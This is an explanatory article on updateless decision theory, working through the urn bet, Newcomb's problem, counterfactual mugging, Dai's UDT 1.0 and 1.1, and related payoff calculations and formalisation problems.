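# Updateless Decision Theory and Choices Whose Payoffs Depend on Hypothetical Roles

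## What does it mean to choose before or after taking the evidence into account?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its acts will lead to. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum for discussing rationality and artificial intelligence. An agent that follows UDT works out which plan looks best before any evidence arrives, then keeps to that plan whatever it learns. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes this as doing whatever one's earlier self would have committed to do. Under the two better-established theories, causal and evidential decision theory, the agent first takes in the evidence and then picks the act that looks best given that evidence. The order makes no difference for most everyday choices, but UDT is interesting because of the cases where it does.

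### A bet on an urn

The utility of an outcome is a number that measures how much the agent values it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines an act's expected utility as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability. To keep the arithmetic simple, let one dollar be worth one unit of utility.

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) describes an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws a ball, shows it to the agent and does not put it back. We can add to this example a bet on the next ball, in which the agent wins $10 if it is red and loses $9 if it is white.

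Before seeing anything, the agent should think the second ball as likely to be red as white. That 1/2 is a prior probability, one the agent holds before making an observation. Suppose the first ball turns out red. Four red balls remain among nine, so the probability of red on the next draw falls to 4/9. This is a posterior probability, and moving from the prior to the posterior is what "updating" means. The general recipe is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis *h* after evidence *e*:

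P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

With "the second ball is red" as the hypothesis and "the first ball is red" as the evidence, the rule gives (4/9 × 1/2) / (1/2), which is 4/9 again. If the first ball is white, the probability that the second is red rises from 1/2 to 5/9.

Under the prior, taking the bet is worth 1/2 × $10 − 1/2 × $9, or 50 cents. After a red ball, the same bet is worth 4/9 × $10 − 5/9 × $9, or about −56 cents. After a white ball, it is worth about $1.56. An agent that updates will therefore decline after red and bet after white.

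An agent can also choose a policy, which assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Here there are two possible observations and two actions, so there are four policies. Each policy has a prior expected utility, which is its average utility weighted by the probabilities the agent held before the first draw.

| Policy | After a red ball | After a white ball | Prior expected utility |
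|---|---|---|---|
| Always bet | bet | bet | $0.50 |
| Bet only after white | decline | bet | $0.78 |
| Bet only after red | bet | decline | −$0.28 |
| Never bet | decline | decline | $0 |

The best policy is to bet only after white, which is also what the updating agent does. An agent that chooses by the prior therefore still looks at the ball and takes the action its policy assigns to that colour. The probabilities it uses to compare policies stay fixed whatever colour it sees.

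The agreement is no accident. The prior expected utility of a policy here is a sum of two parts: the chance of a red ball times what the agent can expect after red, plus the chance of a white ball times what it can expect after white. What the agent would do after red has no bearing on what it earns after white, so it can maximise each part separately, and the action with the highest posterior expected utility is always the right piece of the best policy. This stops being true once somebody pays the agent in one situation for what it would have done in another. (Economists and philosophers often write *ex ante* for the prior standpoint and *ex post* for the posterior one.)

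### Newcomb's problem and the two standard theories

The urn is also simple because betting doesn't affect the balls. Often the probabilities do depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He forgets that studying raises his chance of passing. He needs the probability of passing *if he studies*, and the two standard theories disagree about what that "if" means.

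Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes both theories as one formula with a gap in it. Let *w* range over the ways the world might be, and let u(w) be the utility of each:

EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) × u(w)

The gap is cr(w : a), the agent's confidence in *w* supposing that it performs act *a*. Evidential decision theory (EDT) fills it with an ordinary conditional probability, so an act scores well when doing it would be evidence of a good outcome. Causal decision theory (CDT) fills it with the probability that *w* would come about as a result of the act, so only the act's effects count toward its score. A coin of unknown bias illustrates the difference. Heads on the first toss is evidence that the second will land heads, but doesn't cause it to.

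When an act is good news, it is usually because of its effects, and in those cases the theories agree. The standard case where they disagree is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb. An agent who knows the full setup faces a clear box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty.

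| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A causal decision theorist takes both boxes. The money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and nothing the agent does now can change that. If the agent thinks the box is full with probability *q*, taking only the opaque box is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of *q*.

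An evidential decision theorist takes only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is in it. This holds even if the predictor is far from perfect. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers a predictor that is right only 75% of the time. Taking one box then has an expected value of $750,000, while taking both has an expected value of $251,000 (a 25% chance of the million plus the guaranteed $1,000). With these payoffs, taking one box has the higher expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

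By the same figures, the best policy for the agent to commit to before meeting the predictor is to take one box, since an agent with that policy can expect to find the million. Cooper and colleagues caution that they calculate a policy's value evidentially, by asking what to expect given that the agent has it. A causal decision theorist will agree with the verdict only if committing can still influence the prediction. If the predictor reads the agent's DNA at birth, no later commitment can affect the contents of the box, and CDT favours taking two boxes even well in advance.

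Causal decision theorists can, however, endorse a commitment that is made early enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, although taking one box is still irrational once the predictor has acted.

### Preferring one thing beforehand and another when the time comes

In that position, the choice the agent would like to have settled in advance differs from the one it thinks best when it has to choose. LessWrong's entry on UDT calls an agent dynamically inconsistent if, given the chance to commit early, it would in some cases strictly prefer a different choice from the one it makes in the moment.

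The most familiar examples of people departing from their plans come from impatience. Someone may value $100 in one week as much as $200 in two weeks, yet much prefer the $200 when both payments are a year further off. *Dynamic Choice* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the value people give a reward can rise so steeply as it gets closer that a small early reward overtakes a larger later one. Such a person plans to save and then spends, because their valuation of the two rewards has shifted. In the cases that matter for UDT, the agent departs from the plan even though it wants exactly what it wanted before.

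EDT produces such a case if both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, so that the agent sees their contents before choosing. Meacham takes this variant from Allan Gibbard and William Harper. The predictor is nearly infallible and puts a million dollars in the first box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. Beforehand, an evidential decision theorist would like to commit to taking only the first box whatever she sees, because people with that policy nearly always find the million in it. Once she has looked, her choice gives her no further evidence about the contents, and taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more than taking the first alone, whether the first is full or empty. So she takes both, and because the predictor foresees this, she usually gets only $1,000. Her utilities stay the same throughout, but after she updates on what she sees, the best act by her posterior is not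 part of the best policy by her prior.

Dynamic inconsistency means going against an earlier view about what to do in the situation that has arisen. The bettor who declines after a red ball and bets after a white one is consistent, because both choices are part of a single plan. A mere change of mood is not dynamic inconsistency either. The LessWrong Wiki's *Dynamic inconsistency* contrasts two people. One resolves on Tuesday not to drink the whisky before the weekend, even if she is tempted, and drinks it on Wednesday. The other doesn't feel like swimming on Tuesday and swims on Wednesday. Only the drinker is dynamically inconsistent, because she had already decided what to do if she was tempted.

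### Omega

Most thought experiments about UDT use a predictor named Omega. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, describes Omega as a superintelligence from another galaxy that has played Newcomb's game 100 times and predicted correctly every time. He stresses that Omega rewards people for the choice it predicts, regardless of how they reason.

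Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) makes the assumptions stricter. Omega can work out what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. It is also absolutely honest, so it tells the truth about how a coin landed and what it would have paid had the coin landed the other way. The agent knows that Omega is reliable and honest. The deal is unique, the agent will never meet Omega again, and handing over money has no other effect on what happens.

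These stipulations are meant to block easy answers. In Nesov's case, called counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for $100 after a coin lands tails. Had it landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 to anyone who would pay after tails. One reader of the post replied, "I don't believe you." Another swapped Omega for a friend who spends $100 on a lottery ticket for you, loses, and asks for the money back. A third pointed out that paying the friend is an investment in the friendship, and there is no friendship with Omega. Once the stipulations remove doubt, reputation and the prospect of future dealings, a conflict remains between the policy and the act.

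The stipulations specify Omega's accuracy but not its method. Omega might scan the agent's brain, simulate the agent, or use some other method. The method often hardly matters to an evidential decision theorist, but it can matter a great deal to a causal one, as the DNA test example showed.

### How the idea arose

Economists and philosophers were writing about plans that conflict with later choices long before the thought experiments about Omega. Lotito, an economist at the University of Turin, credits the problem of inconsistent choice through time to a 1956 paper by Strotz about a consumer planning future spending. In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka posed a sharper version. A billionaire will pay a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness and nothing worse. The money arrives in the morning,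 and the person can keep it without drinking. By the afternoon the person has nothing to gain from drinking, and anyone who foresees this will have trouble forming the intention at midnight.

Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen each argued, from the 1980s on, that adopting a plan can change what it is rational to do later, even if it changes none of the payoffs. Gauthier and McClennen also argued that someone who did well to adopt the plan of drinking the toxin should go through with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that conclusion remains contested.

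*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2004) introduced the idea of binding, the power to commit oneself irrevocably to a future course of action. Meacham then proposed cohesive decision theory, a rule for agents who lack that power. The agent scores complete strategies by its initial probabilities and utilities and does what the best strategy prescribes, so it acts as it would have bound itself to act. This is very close to UDT, and a draft of Meacham's paper is dated 20 May 2009, about three months before Dai's post.

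Nesov published counterfactual mugging on LessWrong on 19 March 2009. (A commenter noted that Joshua Von Korff had already come up with a similar case, which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported in 2007.) Dai's post followed on 13 August. He wrote it partly because Yudkowsky's own theory, timeless decision theory, seemed unlikely to appear in print soon. He drew on the forum's discussions and did not mention Gauthier, McClennen or Meacham. He described the problem as that of a computer program that must choose its output for a given input, and remarked that the program never explicitly does Bayesian updating. The name "updateless decision theory" came later, and the Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* points out that the phrase does not occur in the original post.

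## How does updateless decision theory choose?

In Dai's 2009 proposal, the reader imagines being a program that can read its own source code, S. The program receives a string of bits, X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must output a string, Y, which is its decision. The question is what S ought to be, so the program can't choose Y by running S.

### A program that looks for itself in the world

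To compare Y with some alternative Z, the agent considers what would follow if S returned Y on input X. Any program that calls S as a subroutine on X would then get back Y, which *Towards a New Decision Theory* calls a computational consequence. The choice can also have logical consequences. For example, another program might never use S but contain a different subroutine, S′, that always gives the same answer as S. S′ would then return Y on X too, so the agent's choice also affects how that program runs. The link can be looser, with S′ returning only the first bit of S's answer or matching S on only some inputs.

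Updateless decision theory also treats a universe that contains the agent as a program, a long computation that at some point runs S on some input. The agent doesn't know which universe it is in, so it works with a list of candidates, called world-programs (P1, P2, P3 and so on). Each has an execution history, the full record of what happens when it runs. The agent's utility function assigns a number to every combination of histories, with one history for each world-program.

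Often the agent's preferences about one world don't depend on what happens in another. The utility function then splits into a probability for each world-program and a utility for each way that program might run. Those probabilities serve as the agent's prior.

When an input X arrives, the agent decides as follows:

1. It lists the outputs it could give.
2. For each output Y, it works out how likely each combination of histories would be if S returned Y on input X. Dai assigns this job to a "mathematical intuition" and doesn't say how it works.
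3. It averages the utilities of the combinations, weighted by those probabilities.
4. It returns the output with the highest average.

A Bayesian agent would first set the probability of every world that conflicts with X to zero and scale up the probabilities of the rest. Dai's procedure has no such step. Some world-programs never call S with X and contain nothing that depends on S's answer to X. These run the same way whatever the agent chooses, so the agent can leave them out of the comparison to save effort, without changing their probabilities.

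In Dai's program for counterfactual mugging, S never receives the bad news in the run where the coin favours the agent. But in that run, Omega uses a function to predict what S would do if it received the bad news. The run therefore depends on the agent's answer, so the agent still includes it in the calculation after learning that the coin went the other way.

### Getting Bayes' rule back

Dai used the urn of five red and five white balls to show that an agent can learn without ever deleting a possibility. In his version, the agent states a probability of red before each draw. Its score then changes by the base-2 logarithm of that probability if the ball is red, or of one minus that probability if the ball is white. A confident prediction therefore lowers the score only slightly if it is correct, but a lot if it is wrong. The world-program takes a number that fixes the order of the ten balls,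 and before each draw it calls S with the list of colours drawn so far.

Suppose one red ball has come out. The agent has to choose a prediction *p* to return on the input "red", and it considers every order in which the balls might come. In half of these orders the first ball is white, so S never receives the input "red" and *p* has no effect on the score. In the other half, the second ball is red 4/9 of the time. The choice of *p* therefore contributes

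1/2 × [4/9 × log p + 5/9 × log(1 − p)]

to the prior expected score. This is highest at *p* = 4/9, which is also the answer Bayes' rule gives. The agent gets there without striking out the orders that begin with white. They simply make no difference to which *p* is best.

Dai printed a sample run in which the balls came out red, red, white, white, red, red, red, and then white three times. The predictions were 0.5, 0.44, 0.375, 0.43, 0.5, 0.4, 0.25, and then 0 three times, each being the share of red among the balls left in the urn. The total score was about −7.98. Every other order gives the same total, because predicting this way assigns a probability of 1 in 252 to each possible sequence of colours. S doesn't need Bayes' rule to choose its predictions. Dai suggests that it could generate many random functions from histories to predictions, compute the average score of each, and keep the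 best one.

### The 2010 repair

Under the 2009 rule, the agent looks for the best output to the one input it has received, rather than scoring whole functions as in that shortcut. Dai had assumed that optimising each output in this way would also produce the best overall strategy. In a 2010 post, *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy*, he reported an apparent counterexample.

Two copies of the agent run the same code. One receives the input 1 and the other receives 2, and each must answer A or B. Each copy gets $10 if their answers differ and nothing if they match. Both copies want to maximize the total.

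To evaluate the answer A, the copy that sees 1 needs to know what the other copy will do. The other copy has a different input, so its answer may or may not match. A and B look equally bad if the first copy thinks that similar reasoning will probably lead to similar answers, and equally good if it thinks the other copy is as likely to say A as B. Either way, it has no reason to prefer one answer, and neither does the other copy.

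The repair is to compare complete maps from inputs to outputs, which are policies. Here there are four.

| Answer on input 1 | Answer on input 2 | Total for the two copies |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Each copy ignores its number while picking the best policy from the table, then looks up the answer that policy assigns to its number. Two policies tie for best, so the code needs a tie-breaking rule, such as taking the first one listed. Since both copies run the same code, they pick the same policy and collect the $20.

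McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, states both versions formally. Let E be a combination of execution histories, one for each world-program, and let U(E) be its utility. In the original version, now called UDT1 or UDT 1.0, the mathematical intuition is a function M(X, Y, E). It gives the probability of E if the agent returns Y on input X, and the agent chooses the Y that maximises Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E). In the repaired version, UDT 1.1, the intuition takes a whole policy *f* in place of X and Y. The expected utility of a policy is

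EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E)

The agent finds the policy *f*\* with the highest expected utility, without using the input X, and then outputs *f*\*(X). As McAllister points out, an agent that remembers *f*\* never has to do another expected-utility calculation.

The original version, UDT 1.0, can reach $20 if it has the right beliefs. The copy that sees 1 answers A if it is certain that the other will answer B, and the copy that sees 2 answers B if it is certain that the other will answer A. But UDT 1.0 has no step that would generate those beliefs, so the mathematical intuition would have to supply them.

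A UDT 1.0 agent can also choose badly because of its beliefs about its own choices. In an example from LessWrong, someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and they pay nothing if the two choices differ. If the agent is confident that it would have chosen $10 in the other case, it expects to get nothing by choosing $20, so it may choose $10. A UDT 1.1 agent compares choosing $10 in both cases with choosing $20 in both cases, and always takes the $20.

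*UDT1.01 The Story So Far*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains this by treating the agent in each situation as a separate player in one large game. Although the players share a utility function, they can get stuck in a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. "$10 on both sides" is an example. A UDT 1.0 agent acts like a single player who takes everyone else's move as given, whereas a UDT 1.1 agent chooses all the players' moves together.

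The repair requires an enormous amount of computation. If the agent makes one of |O| observations at each of *n* steps and has |A| actions to choose from, it has roughly |A| to the power of |O|ⁿ policies to check. With two observations, two actions and ten steps, it might have to act at 1,023 different points, which gives 2¹⁰²³ policies, or about 10³⁰⁸. No shortcut works in general, because for any policy, one can describe an environment that rewards only that policy and punishes every other. An agent that skips a policy might therefore miss the only good one. UDT 1.1 is best read as a definition of the right choice, since using it to find that choice is infeasible in all but small problems.

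### When updating costs nothing

In most problems, the agent can choose its response to each observation separately, as it could with the bet on the urn. Suppose the world is in one of several states *s*, with prior probability P(s), and in each state the agent makes one observation *o*. A policy π assigns an action π(o) to each observation *o*. Suppose also that the agent's utility in *s* depends only on *s* and the action it takes there, so we can write it as u(s, π(o)).

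The prior expected utility of π is the sum of P(s) × u(s, π(o)) over all the states. Now group together the states that produce the same observation. Within each group, P(s) equals P(o) × P(s | o), so

EU(π) = Σ_o P(o) Σ_s P(s | o) × u(s, π(o))

The inner sum is the posterior expected utility of taking the action π(o) after observing *o*. That action appears only in this inner sum, so an agent that always updates and then takes the action that looks best follows the best policy. The factor P(o) weights each group in the total but can't change which action is best within the group. If P(o) is zero, the group contributes nothing, and the best policy may prescribe any action there.

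Statisticians have long known this result, which they usually state in terms of losses rather than utilities. The rule with the lowest average loss under the prior is the one that minimises the expected loss under the posterior for each set of data. The online notes *Bayesian decision theory* trace this to Wald, Blackwell, and Lehmann and Casella. The result explains why a UDT agent will nearly always look like an ordinary Bayesian.

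The derivation fails if the agent's payoff depends on what it would do after a different observation, as in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and puts $1 million in one box if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the million, would leave the $1,000 in the other. The agent's policy then affects its chance of seeing the million. If that chance were fixed, the best policy would be to always take both boxes. But an agent that would take both boxes on seeing the million has only a 1% chance of seeing it, and its expected winnings are about $11,000. An agent that would take only the million has a 99% chance of seeing it. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, put the expected winnings of that policy at $990,010, assuming that the agent takes the $1,000 if the other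 box is empty.

The same dependence can be a reason not to pay. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* includes a problem called XOR blackmail, in which a house has a 1% chance of termites that would cost $10,000 to fix. Omega sends the owner a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the owner will respond to the letter by sending Omega $100. An evidential decision theorist who has read the letter pays, because paying means that there are no termites. But an owner whose policy is to pay gets the letter in the 99% of cases where the house is fine, and loses $199 on average, including the cost of termites. An owner whose policy is to refuse gets the letter only if there are termites, and loses $100 on average. The chance of termites is 1% under both policies, so paying only changes how often the letter comes.

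Some people will feel that problems like these are unfair to the agent because its payoff depends on things it never does. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* describes this as a disagreement about which problems are fair. For an agent that updates, a problem is fair if the payoff depends only on its behaviour given the inputs it actually received, while for an updateless agent the payoff can depend on its behaviour given any input, whether or not it received that input.

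The derivation also fails if several deciders share one policy. The problem of the numbered copies has only one possible state of the world, and both observations occur in it, so the observations no longer divide the states into separate groups. The payoff depends on whether π(1) and π(2) differ, which a sum with one term for each observation cannot express.

A single person can face the same table of payoffs. Someone might wake with amnesia on two consecutive days, in a red room and then a blue one, and win money only by pressing different buttons on the two days. Or they might wake just once, while a predictor works out which button they would have pressed in a room of the other colour and pays them if it differs from the one they press. The same policy wins in both variants, which is to press one button in a red room and the other in a blue room.

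### Choosing policies and choosing actions

A blackmail case shows the difference between the two ways of choosing. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) imagine a wealthy artificial agent that trades on the stock market. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly has written a virus that would crash the market, costing the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once the researcher releases the virus, the agent has a day to stop it by paying $100 million. The researcher will release it only if quite sure that the agent will pay.

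Once the virus is out, an agent that chooses actions pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this, and so releases the virus. An agent that chooses policies compares "pay if blackmailed", which costs $100 million, with "refuse if blackmailed", which costs nothing because the researcher never releases the virus.

Soares and Fallenstein generalise from this, arguing that an agent that selects policies can always choose the policy of acting as if it had updated, but an agent that updates can't always imitate the best policy. They conclude that policy selection does better whenever the two agents would act differently. That is correct if "better" means a higher average under the prior, since the updating agent's behaviour is one of the policies that the other agent considered and rejected. The policy selector can still do worse in some situations. If the researcher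 were fallible and released the virus by mistake, an agent that refused would lose $50 million more than one that paid.

To act as it would have committed itself to act, an agent has to evaluate whole policies and leave its observations out of the evaluation. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent could rank policies but still update first, which would gain it nothing. It would take the released virus as given and again rank "pay" above "refuse".

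They treat whether to update as a separate question from how the agent works out the consequences of its choice. The agent might do the latter evidentially, as in EDT, or causally, as in CDT. The third option they consider comes from functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, in which the agent supposes that its decision algorithm gives a different output wherever it runs. Combining each of these three methods with updating or not updating gives six theories.

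| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| FDT with updating | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

In the last column, two agents with identical source code each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agents have no observation to update on, so being updateless changes nothing. An updateless causal decision theorist still defects, because its choice has no physical effect on its twin.

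### What the theory leaves open

The twin's case shows how heavily UDT relies on Dai's "mathematical intuition". Under UDT, the agent chooses the policy with the best consequences, but the theory doesn't specify how a copy's choice or Omega's prediction depends on the agent's choice.

People who discuss the theory disagree about what kind of answer Dai intended. According to LessWrong, consequences in UDT work as they do in EDT. MacDermott and colleagues accept that Dai meant the theory to be evidential but prefer to class it with FDT, though they note that the theories are hard to compare because neither has a formal definition. They think updateless EDT would be an adequate substitute for FDT in practice, since the two seem to differ only on problems that philosophers consider badly defined. Updateless EDT has the advantage that an agent could learn what it needs by watching similar agents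 and recording how they fare. By contrast, nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could find out what would happen if every instance of its source code behaved differently.

A deterministic program gives exactly one output on a given input. If S in fact returns A, then supposing that it returns B is like supposing that 2 + 2 = 5, and it is unclear what would follow. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles.

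One approach is to draw a graph in which the agent's algorithm is a node, change that node's output, and trace the effects. The agent would have to recognise its own algorithm wherever it occurs, perhaps in an unfamiliar programming language, and know how the change affects algorithms that are similar but not identical to its own. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The right graph for that opponent is easy to draw by hand, but they know of no general method for deriving such graphs from a description of the world.

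Another approach uses formal proof. The agent starts with the best conceivable outcome and looks for a proof that one of its actions would lead to it. If it finds none, it moves on to the next best. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* applies this search to the twin prisoner's dilemma. The agent can't prove that either cooperating or defecting gets it a payoff of 3, because its twin will make the same choice. It then moves on to 2, proves that cooperating gets it 2, and cooperates.

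The method has to determine whether a proof exists, which no real computer can do in general, and it handles chance poorly because it looks for certainties. It can also go wrong in simple cases. Suppose a program always outputs "Low" and gets 1, when "Medium" would have gotten it 2 and "High" 3. A search for the program's best option can prove that the program never outputs "Medium". In standard logic a false statement implies anything, so the search can also prove that if the program outputs "Medium", it gets 3. If the search checks "Medium" before "High", it recommends "Medium" instead of "High".

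An agent that runs the search on its own algorithm avoids this problem. If it proved that it never takes some action, it could also prove that the action leads to the best outcome. It would then either take that action, contradicting the proof, or take another that it had proved just as good. Even so, Soares and Fallenstein doubt that logical implication is the right way to interpret "what would happen if".

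Skill at prediction can also hurt such an agent. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Vladimir Slepnev, a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human perfectly. The human knows this and writes 9, and the agent predicts this and writes 1.

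## Why does the theory pay in counterfactual mugging?

Nesov's counterfactual mugging is the standard case in which UDT and its rivals disagree. Omega tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000 provided it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The agent's only decision is whether to pay when asked.

Omega never asks the agent for anything after heads, so a policy only has to specify what to do after tails. *SUDT*, a post that sets out a simplified formal version of UDT, accordingly counts one situation that calls for a decision. With two possible actions, there are two policies. Their prior expected utilities, again with one dollar worth one unit, are

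EU(pay) = 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

EU(refuse) = 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

A UDT agent compares these two numbers and pays. It keeps the heads term in the sum even after learning that the coin landed tails.

Dai's program in *Towards a New Decision Theory* gives the same difference, though it reverses Nesov's heads and tails. The agent starts with $100. Using Nesov's labels, an agent that pays ends up with nothing after tails and $10,100 after heads, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses has $100 either way.

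### What the stipulations rule out

Several of Nesov's conditions rule out reasons for paying that even an updating agent could accept. If the agent had known about the deal in advance, it could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party should it ever refuse Omega. After tails, it would have to choose between losing $100 and losing $1,000, so it should pay under any decision theory. In *Counterfactual Mugging* the agent first hears of the game when Omega announces the result, so it cannot sign such a contract in advance.

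Nesov specified that the deal would be offered only once after a reader replied that the answer depended entirely on whether there would be more rounds. Being disposed to pay is worth $4,950 per game before the coin is tossed. Another commenter calculated that if paying now meant the agent would also pay next time, losing the $100 would be worth it as long as the chance of a next time was above about 2%.

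Other readers appealed to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. One reader suggested that if half of the agent's counterparts are collecting $10,000, the others should accept a loss for the group's benefit. Nesov ruled out this argument by making the coin deterministic, so that it lands tails in practically every branch. He said he wanted to remove the excuse that some other real version of the agent gets the prize.

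This led to a complaint that a coin certain to land tails isn't fair. But the 0.5 in the calculation describes what the agent knew before the toss, and a deterministic coin is fair in that sense if the agent couldn't tell which way it would land. Omega could even know the result in advance, as long as this didn't influence its decision to play. If Omega offered the game only when it knew the coin would land tails, nobody would collect the $10,000, and a policy of paying would lose $100 per game.

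### Why CDT and EDT refuse

When an agent that updates learns that the coin landed tails, it assigns zero probability to all worlds where the coin landed heads. In every remaining world, it has $100 less if it pays than if it refuses.

A causal decision theorist asks what paying would bring about. It would bring about the loss of $100, and it can't change how the coin landed or what Omega would have done after heads. Paying is therefore worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. (The agent might reason differently if it suspected that it was itself a simulation Omega was running to make the prediction, a thought that Cooper and colleagues explore for Newcomb's problem.)

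EDT gives the same answer, which may be surprising, since it recommends taking only one box in Newcomb's problem. There, the agent doesn't yet know whether the million is in the box, and taking one box is evidence that it is. In counterfactual mugging, paying is strong evidence that Omega would have paid out had the coin landed heads, but the agent already knows that the coin landed tails. The agent is certain it won't receive that payment, so the evidence adds nothing to the value of paying.

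Neither theory's answer depends on the size of the prize or on how well Omega predicts. An updating agent would still refuse if Omega predicted perfectly and would have paid $10 billion after heads, because the agent would receive the prize only in worlds it has ruled out.

Both kinds of agent would have wanted to commit to paying if they had heard about the deal early enough, so they are dynamically inconsistent in counterfactual mugging.

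### When an updateless agent refuses

An updateless agent pays in Nesov's case because, judged before the coin toss, a policy of paying has a higher expected value than a policy of refusing. It would refuse if different payoffs or probabilities reversed that comparison.

Suppose Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. Let *p* be the chance that it predicts payment from an agent that would in fact pay, and let *r* be the chance that it predicts payment from an agent that would refuse. Then

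EU(pay) = 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × *p* × $10,000

EU(refuse) = 0.5 × *r* × $10,000

With Nesov's stakes, paying is better when *p* − *r* is more than 0.01, meaning that choosing to pay makes the favourable prediction more likely by more than one percentage point. Dai wrote only that it must do so "by a sufficiently large margin".

If Omega is right with the same probability *a* about both kinds of agent, then *p* is *a* and *r* is 1 − *a*. Paying wins when *a* exceeds 0.505, and at exactly 0.505 both policies are worth $2,475. If Omega does no better than guessing, refusing is $50 better on average, since the agent is as likely to get the prize either way. In general, the accuracy has to exceed

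1/2 + cost / (2 × prize)

so a prize of $1,000 would require a predictor that is right more than 55% of the time, and a prize of $200 would require more than 75%. The 50.05% threshold in Newcomb's problem has the same form, with $1,000 as the cost and $1,000,000 as the prize.

Doubts about Omega's honesty work a little differently, because a liar never pays the prize. Another commenter put the threshold for paying at a 1% chance that Omega is both right and trustworthy, since a policy of paying costs $50 on average and a genuine Omega's prize is worth $5,000 on average. This assumes that the liar really tosses a coin and asks for money only after tails. A con man would more likely announce tails every time. In that case, the policy would break even if just under 2% of the people claiming to be Omega were genuine.

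Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmail case in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) where the blackmailer's error rate in predicting the agent matters in the same way. An agent that would pay always gets blackmailed and loses $1,000. An agent that would refuse gets blackmailed only if the blackmailer wrongly expects it to pay, but then it loses $1,000,000. If that mistake happens 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, so their agent refuses. At any error rate above 0.1%, refusing costs more than $1,000 on average, so the agent pays.

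Whether an updateless agent pays also depends on the size and likelihood of the payments. If Omega asked for $10,000 after tails and paid only $100 after heads, a policy of paying would lose $4,950 on average, so the agent would refuse. A popular argument for paying in the comments on Nesov's post appeals to regret. If the coin landed heads and Omega announced that it would have handed over $10,000 but foresaw a refusal, anyone would wish they had been the sort of person who pays. But as another commenter pointed out, someone who missed out on the $100 in the reversed case would have the same regret, even though paying loses money on average there.

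Changing the odds can make paying the better policy again. If Omega had only a one-in-a-billion chance of asking for the $10,000, and otherwise paid $100 to anyone who would have handed it over, an agent with a policy of paying would almost always collect $100. Prior expected utility includes both outcomes, not just the one in which the agent regrets missing a prize.

So far, one dollar has been worth one unit of utility however much the agent has. Suppose the prize is only $101. An agent with this linear utility still pays, because the policy gains 50 cents on average. Now take an agent that has $1,000 and whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth, so that each further dollar is worth less than the last. If it refuses, it has $1,000 for certain. If its policy is to pay, it ends up with $900 or $1,101, and

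0.5 × log 900 + 0.5 × log 1,101 < log 1,000

because 900 × 1,101 is 990,900, which is less than 1,000 squared. This agent follows UDT and refuses. It would need a prize above $111.11 to change its answer, or more than $10,100 of its own to accept the original $101.

One commenter was reluctant to pay even in Nesov's original case because money has diminishing returns. With logarithmic utility, that would justify refusing only for someone who started with about $101 or less. The value of extra money would have to fall off much faster to justify refusing for most people.

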